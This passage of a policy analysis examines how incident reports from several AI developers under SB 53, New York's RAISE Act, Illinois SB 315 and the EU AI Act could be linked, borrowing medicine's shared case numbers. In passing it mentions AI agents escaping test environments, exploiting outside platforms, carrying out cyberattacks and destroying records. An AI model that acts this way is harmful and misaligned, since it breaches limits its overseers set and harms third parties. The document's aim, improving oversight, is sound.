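There is no public sign that the AI Office and Cal OES can match their reports. SB 53 requires four items in a report and the Code requires nine. The two lists share little beyond dates and a description of what happened, and neither includes reports made to other authorities. Even the dates may not match, because the Code requires a start and an end date and California requires only one date. The AI Office gives each complaint about an AI system a reference number, as Help Net Security explains, but it is unclear whether incident reports get one.

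In Scenario C, P and Q would each report to both authorities, making four reports. The AI Office could compare the two it received, and Cal OES could compare the other two. P and Q would each know that their own two reports described the same attack, but nobody would have all four reports.

California's sharing rules make it hard to combine the reports. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. The list doesn't include foreign governments or developers. It is probably meant to be complete, because the law exempts these reports from records requests and then names who may receive them, though a lawyer could argue that it only gives examples. Cal OES may therefore not be free to send Q a copy of P's report, even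 if it describes what Q's model did.

European law is a little more open, because Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. There is no public sign of one with California, and it is unclear whether a state's emergency office would qualify. A shared identifier would help officials recognise two reports on the same event, but it would not permit them to exchange the reports.

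P and Q could avoid much of this by sending each authority a copy of what they sent the other authority, though neither law requires them to.

One event may produce more reports as more states adopt laws like SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If those states also required reports from both developers, the attack in Scenario C would produce eight reports to four authorities.

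### What a reader can conclude

If no event involves more than two developers and each developer reports an event only once, 40 reports must describe between 20 and 40 events. Any number of other events could also have happened, because some may produce no report.

A second number would help a great deal. Suppose Cal OES published both the number of reports, R, and the number of separate events they described, E. Assuming two developers per event, R − E is the number of events that both reported. With 40 reports on 30 events, that is 10. A reader could then apply the two-list method without knowing any names:

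estimated events = (R / 2)² / (R − E) = 20² / 10 = 40

This shortcut divides the reports equally between the two lists, so it is inaccurate when some developers report much more often than others. If one developer in each pair reported 80% of the time and the other 20%, the estimate would be about 63 instead of 40. Officials could avoid this error by putting the developers that report more often on one list and the rest on the other, but outsiders could not.

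California's first total could easily be zero, since neither the attack on Hugging Face nor Anthropic's and Meta's cases triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Yet the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. In the same week in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. A zero would therefore reflect SB 53's threshold more than how safely the models had behaved.

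A higher total in the EU than in California would not show that AI does more harm in Europe, because the EU's reporting threshold is much lower.

A total also wouldn't show which developers are careful. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching old test records, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. Even if the totals were broken down by company, the one with the most reports might be the one that searched hardest.

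California's yearly totals may soon become harder to compare. The governor's expert panel wants developers to report more kinds of incident, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. If a wider definition becomes law, the total will probably rise even if nothing else changes. Readers could still compare the years if Cal OES published how many of the reported incidents would have counted under the old definition.

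## How could reports of the same event be linked, and who proposes it?

Authorities could link reports of the same event if each report named the other models involved and carried a common case number, as reports on the side effects of medicines do. No bill appears to propose this for AI. The recommendations now before California's lawmakers would widen and speed up reporting, and New York and Illinois have largely copied SB 53's definitions.

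### How medicine handles several suspects

Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner from one company and an antibiotic from another. The antibiotic strengthens the blood thinner's effect, and she has a serious bleed. Each drug would have been safe without the other, and both companies may hear of the case.

Drug companies and regulators exchange such cases in a common electronic format called E2B. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body in which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards, maintains it. An E2B report covers one patient and lists the drugs she took, whoever made them. The sender gives each drug a role:

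- suspect, if the drug may have caused the reaction;
- interacting, if it may have done so together with another drug;
- concomitant, if she was taking it at the time but nobody suspects it.

For the bleed, the sender marks both drugs as interacting. Nobody has to decide which company's product was the main cause before sending the report, and the "interacting" label is not a finding of fault.

The first organisation to send the case electronically also gives it a worldwide case number. If a company sends the report to a regulator, which passes it to another regulator, each adds its own reference but keeps the worldwide number. Anyone who receives the case twice by different routes can then see that it is the same case.

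The number doesn't link reports that two people make independently. If the patient tells one company and her doctor tells the other, her bleed gets two worldwide numbers. So the European Medicines Agency also compares the reports themselves in EudraVigilance, the EU database of suspected side effects that it runs. Software looks for pairs that match on details such as age, sex, drugs, reaction and dates. People check the likely pairs, and the agency merges confirmed duplicates into one master case.

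In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must report if it learns of information reasonably suggesting that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. If one company's pump gives an overdose and another company's monitor fails to sound the alarm, both companies must report, even if one device contributed more to the harm. Hospitals must also tell the manufacturer about such a death if they know who made the device. Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses an AI tool will have to inform the company that sells it about an incident, but nobody has to tell the developers of the models inside the tool.

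Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) central database because the law requires them to. This suggests that a clear duty on manufacturers can supply most of what a regulator knows, though it doesn't show how many incidents go unreported.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The medical labels fit the scenarios well. In Scenario A, P's and Q's models would both be "interacting". If one of the agents had relied on a third developer's weather model, that model might be "concomitant". In Scenario B, P's and Q's models would both be "suspect". The merged model in Scenario C resembles a pill that combines two active substances, and an E2B report can list each substance in such a pill.

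The labels would be hard to fill in. A drug usually comes in a box with its name on it, so a doctor can list what the patient took. But the hospital in Scenario B may not know which models its tool uses, and neither trading firm in Scenario A knows that the other uses an agent. If P filled in an E2B-style report on the blackout, it would probably list only its own model.

Matching also works best when there is a patient. Two reports about a 71-year-old woman who bled on 3 March after taking the same two drugs probably concern the same woman. Officials could match reports on Scenario B in a similar way. But if P reported odd offers in an electricity market and Q reported a customer's complaint about withheld supply, officials would find nothing in the reports to link them unless both companies already knew about the blackout.

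Many reports on medicines start with doctors or patients, who have no stake in which company is at fault. Under Article 55 and SB 53, the reports come from the developers, and each has a reason to blame another developer's model.

Reports of AI incidents will be easier to link at first because there will be few of them. EudraVigilance needs software for this because it holds millions of reports, but one official could probably read everything that developers send to the AI Office or Cal OES in the next year or two.

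### Naming the other models in the report

The easiest change would be to add a box to the form for any other AI model that the developer knows or suspects was involved, its developer if known, and what it did. The Commission wrote its own form and could add the box. The states may not need new laws to do the same. New York's list of what the reporting mechanism must contain begins "includes all of the following", which sets a minimum, and California's four items are also a minimum.

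In the attack on the payments company, P could then tell Cal OES that Q's agents seemed to have destroyed the records, and Cal OES could ask Q about it. Wei and Heim do not propose this box, but they give the reason for it. Several companies along the supply chain may hold information about an AI incident, and a second source can fill gaps in the first.

A developer could use the box to shift blame. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for different designs. A company that fears a fine will describe its competitor's model more eagerly than its own. The form could reduce this problem by covering what the other model did but not how much it contributed, as the medical labels do.

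P might also name the wrong model. Software that looks for the agent responsible for a failure still errs in more than a quarter of cases, so an official should treat an entry in the box as a lead to check. A company may worry about a lawsuit if it names a competitor in writing. Wei and Heim say lawmakers should settle in advance whether courts can order the disclosure of incident reports. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law protected their reports from such disclosure.

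The box should therefore cover only what the developer already knows. Requiring developers to investigate competitors' models would be far more burdensome, and P has no access to Q's records.

### A shared case number

Cal OES could assign a number to the first report of an event and send that number to the developer, for other reporters to cite. If P reported the payments attack and received, for example, the number CA-2027-014, P could include it in its report to the AI Office, and Q could include it in its reports to both authorities. Each authority would then see that its two reports described the same attack, without having to read the other authority's files.

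But someone has to tell Q the number. A drug's case number spreads because the report itself goes from a company to a regulator and often on to other companies. P's report goes only to Cal OES. The payments company would be well placed to tell Q, since it is likely to be in touch with both developers. In Scenario B, the software company could pass on the number. In Scenario A, only the grid operator could, and it would first have to find out that agents were involved.

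Several authorities may also each give the same incident a different number. Wei and Heim cite American cybersecurity as a warning, because 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other. They mention an alternative that Dixon and Frase proposed in 2024, in which governments, companies and non-profits would keep their own systems but adopt a common reporting standard. The OECD and others are working on a common format for AI incidents, though Wei and Heim expect that it may be hard to get the industry to adopt one.

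Q would learn little from the number itself, only that somebody had reported the attack, which it could probably guess. The author would start with the number if the only alternative were nothing, because authorities could introduce it without sharing any confidential reports.

### One report on behalf of everyone

Another option is to require a single report covering both developers. P and Q could agree that P would file for both, or the law could designate a lead reporter. The authority would then get one coherent account and count the event once.

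A joint report would require two competitors to open their logs to each other within days of a disaster. Wei and Heim note that lawmakers still have to consider how antitrust law applies when companies share safety information. P and Q might also disagree about what happened, and a joint report could hide the disagreement that an investigator most needs to see.

Choosing the leader is harder still, because if the law picked the developer whose model contributed most, each company could say that another company's model had. Research on data breaches suggests that companies exploit such loopholes. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. According to Wei and Heim, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

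A safer version would let P and Q file together but keep each responsible for the report, so neither could justify failing to report by pointing to the other's duty.

A single recipient for all reports is a separate and more promising idea, though people often mention the two together. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports on anything from ecological damage to railway accidents and passes each one to the agency responsible. A similar centre for AI could receive reports from both P and Q, notice that they match, and send both to California, New York and any other state entitled to them. It would need money and a legal basis, probably in federal law, and it would still depend on both developers reporting.

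### A duty on the company that combined the models

In a pipeline, the company that built the product has information about both models' parts in an incident, and users are most likely to report problems to it. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with product problems had reported them to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. They expect more service providers to build on several developers' models, and suggest that both these companies and the developers may benefit from running channels for user reports.

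From December 2027, the EU will require some of these companies to report incidents, but only for high-risk products. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act put obligations only on model developers, and so don't cover these companies. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

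The strongest objection to a reporting duty on everyone who connects two models is how many people and companies it would cover. SB 53 applies to the few developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, while this duty could reach a student with a weekend project. A full report with a root cause analysis would be too much to ask of most of those covered.

A lighter duty would be enough to link the reports. The law could require the company to tell each developer whose model was in the product that a death or serious injury had occurred, and to give them all the same case reference. American hospitals already do something similar for device manufacturers. In Scenario B, P and Q would both learn of the death, and neither could claim that it had no reason to suspect its model. The software company might still keep quiet to protect itself, since it designed the faulty connection.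 The duty would not help in Scenario A, which has no such company, or in Scenario C, where M could be anonymous.

### Matching by the authorities

Officials can also match reports themselves, as the European Medicines Agency does. They would need enough detail in each report, including the place, time and victim, and permission to see reports that other authorities hold.

New York's law gives its new AI office more freedom to share incident reports than California's law gives Cal OES. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the office to send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and mentions the need to coordinate with other agencies as something to consider. That phrase isn't expressly limited to American authorities, so the office could probably send Q's report to Cal OES, and perhaps to the EU's AI Office too. Cal OES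 has a narrower list of recipients, and it is doubtful that "appropriate state agencies" includes another state's agencies, so New York may be able to send reports more easily than it can receive them.

California's officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security before passing on a report, while New York's "may consider" them. Developers could object that a report filed in New York might reach a foreign government that protects it less well. New York's exemption from public-records requests covers a transmitted report, but it cannot bind a recipient abroad.

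In other industries, reports can move between many authorities. Wei and Heim describe five levels of pesticide reporting in the United States, with local systems passing information up to state and national ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally admits a country to its incident system only if the country already has a national one. Such chains let the lower levels filter out reports that are only of local interest. When an AI incident involves several developers, this filtering could remove one of two reports that should be linked, because each developer's part of the incident often looks minor.

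California has not yet made this choice. *Trust but Verify* urges the state to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Michael Chen and Kevin Wei, of Wei and Heim, were among its writers, and Chen has since moved to Cal OES, the office that will decide.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

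They matter for linking because two models can interact in the same harmful way several times before anyone dies. Suppose the electricity market in Scenario A had halted trading three times that spring, each time just before two agents withdrew too much supply. A report on those halts from the market operator would have given the authorities a reason, months before the blackout, to ask which models the firms were using.

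The EU's medical device rules already count an incident as serious if it "might have led" to a death. The AI Act's definition is similar but requires actual harm. SB 53 also requires actual harm, except in its deception category.

The obvious drawback of reporting near misses is the number of reports. If the ratio of 300 near misses to one harmful event held for AI, ten harmful events a year would come with 3,000 near misses, and an office set up for a handful of reports would struggle to read them. Wei and Heim warn that reports can overwhelm the system if thresholds are too low. They also find that most near-miss systems are voluntary, and that researchers agree companies and individuals who report their own near misses should not be punished.

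The American Aviation Safety Reporting System is the model people usually cite. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. When the rail industry copied the system, only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and keep technical details secret, would be more like airlines than railways.

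The author shares that doubt about developers reporting on each other. Market operators, hospitals and testing companies have less to lose by reporting, so a voluntary channel for them might produce more reports. The testing company Irregular, for example, had evidence from several developers' tests, and no single developer had all of it.

### Would New York or Illinois catch Scenario A?

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) would not require P or Q to report Scenario A, if "loss of control" is read the same way that excludes the scenario in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in summer 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the Illinois law closely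 follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws.

The Illinois wording comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in May. The enacted law may differ in places. The table gives the author's reading.

| | California | New York | Illinois, May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
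| Who receives the report | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Scenario A | Nobody reports | Nobody reports | Nobody reports |
| Scenario B | Nobody reports | Nobody reports | Nobody reports |
| Scenario C | P and Q report | P and Q report | Probably nobody reports |

All three texts use the same four categories of critical safety incident and the same phrase, "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Scenario A therefore falls outside the New York and Illinois laws for the same reasons it falls outside California's, unless a court or regulator reads "loss of control" more broadly.

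New York may settle that point sooner than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the new office can make rules. If that power extends to defining "loss of control", the office could include agents that act without supervision, and P and Q would both have to report the death. The blackout's location would probably not matter, because the law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A widely sold model would meet that test. The reporting duty also applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

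New York's shorter deadline does matter when a report is due. In the payments attack, P knew on 1 May that its agents had taken part, and the company announced on 20 May that its losses had passed $1 billion. P would have until 4 June to tell Cal OES, but only until 23 May to tell New York. New York's 72 hours would have started earlier if credible estimates of the loss had appeared sooner, because P needs only facts that support a reasonable belief. This is close to the EU Code's test of reasonable suspicion, except that New York's "reasonable belief" concerns whether a critical safety incident has occurred, and the law does not say when Q has to realise that its own model was part of it.

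Three days is little time to identify another developer's model, so P's first report will usually describe only P's side. New York, like California, allows a developer to amend its report but doesn't require it to. Wei and Heim suggest that a quick first report with later additions may suit severe AI incidents. When an incident involves several developers, the additions would have to be compulsory to be of much use.

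Illinois differs from the other two states in Scenario C. The May text says that "frontier developer" does not include the person who originally trained a model when an unaffiliated person creates "a modified or derivative version" of it. The sensible reading is that P isn't responsible for the altered version. Read literally, the text would mean that P stopped being a frontier developer altogether as soon as a stranger altered its model, which cannot be the intention. A merged model is a derivative of both P's and Q's models, so neither developer would have to report the attack.

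M takes over the duty only if M meets the definition for the new version. The definition requires training a frontier model, and averaging weights is not training. If M had instead fine-tuned P's model, even briefly, M might have become a frontier developer under the Illinois text, though the drafters may not have intended that. The Illinois text counts the original training run towards the total and omits the words "the person has used", which a small modifier could rely on in California.

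A good argument for the Illinois rule is that whoever changes a model is better placed to know about the change. But for merged models, the rule removes two possible reporters and may not add a third. If the enacted law kept this wording, developers in Scenario C would file six reports under the four laws, two each to the AI Office, Cal OES and New York's office.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI made the most specific proposal from a developer on 21 August 2026, when it called on LinkedIn for SB 53 to be widened. It wants developers to watch models in training or evaluation for behavior that "could bypass" an outside party's security controls "and compromise" that party's confidential information. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

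The word "could" improves on SB 53 because it would cover failed attempts, but the rest of the wording is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face fits, though the use of the German wiki as a noticeboard may not, because a public wiki has few controls to bypass. None of the three scenarios fits, because customers were using the models, not the developers' own testers.

The word "and" in the rule could leave a gap when two developers test their agents at the same time. Suppose P's agent breaks through a hospital's login page and copies nothing, and Q's agent then finds the way open and copies the patient records. P could say that its agent only bypassed the controls, and Q could say that its agent only compromised the information. Lawmakers could close this gap by replacing "and" with "or", or by covering conduct that contributes to such a breach.

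OpenAI is asking for a rule shaped around an attack it has already disclosed, but the rule would have covered something that SB 53 did not. Engadget also quotes OpenAI as asking for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing internal controls. Neither request would help officials link one developer's report to another's, because OpenAI did not propose naming other companies' models or sharing a case number.

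### What California may do next

In November, the governor's expert panel went further. It recommended wider reporting, a 48-hour deadline and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state agency that wrote the report consulted Cal OES as well as the experts, according to the Governor of California's announcement. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

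Wider reporting might still miss the scenarios with a single death. The panel's report covers only catastrophic risk, so a bill that follows it closely could add escapes from testing environments but leave out the hospital tool. Neither the announcement nor the CalMatters story mentions events involving several developers.

Two of the recommendations could still help with linking. One is to license the independent auditors who test models. California could make reporting a condition of the license, which might cover testing companies such as Irregular. Auditors may need such a requirement. A member of METR's staff told a state Senate hearing that they feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The panel also suggested that the state might assign evaluations itself, which would weaken that pressure.

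The other is the shutdown power, which officials can use only if they know which model to stop. In Scenario A, halting either agent would have broken the spiral, but during the power failure officials would have had no report from P or Q and no list of the models behind the offers. Lawmakers creating the shutdown power would therefore have a practical reason to require the names of all the models involved, including other developers' models.
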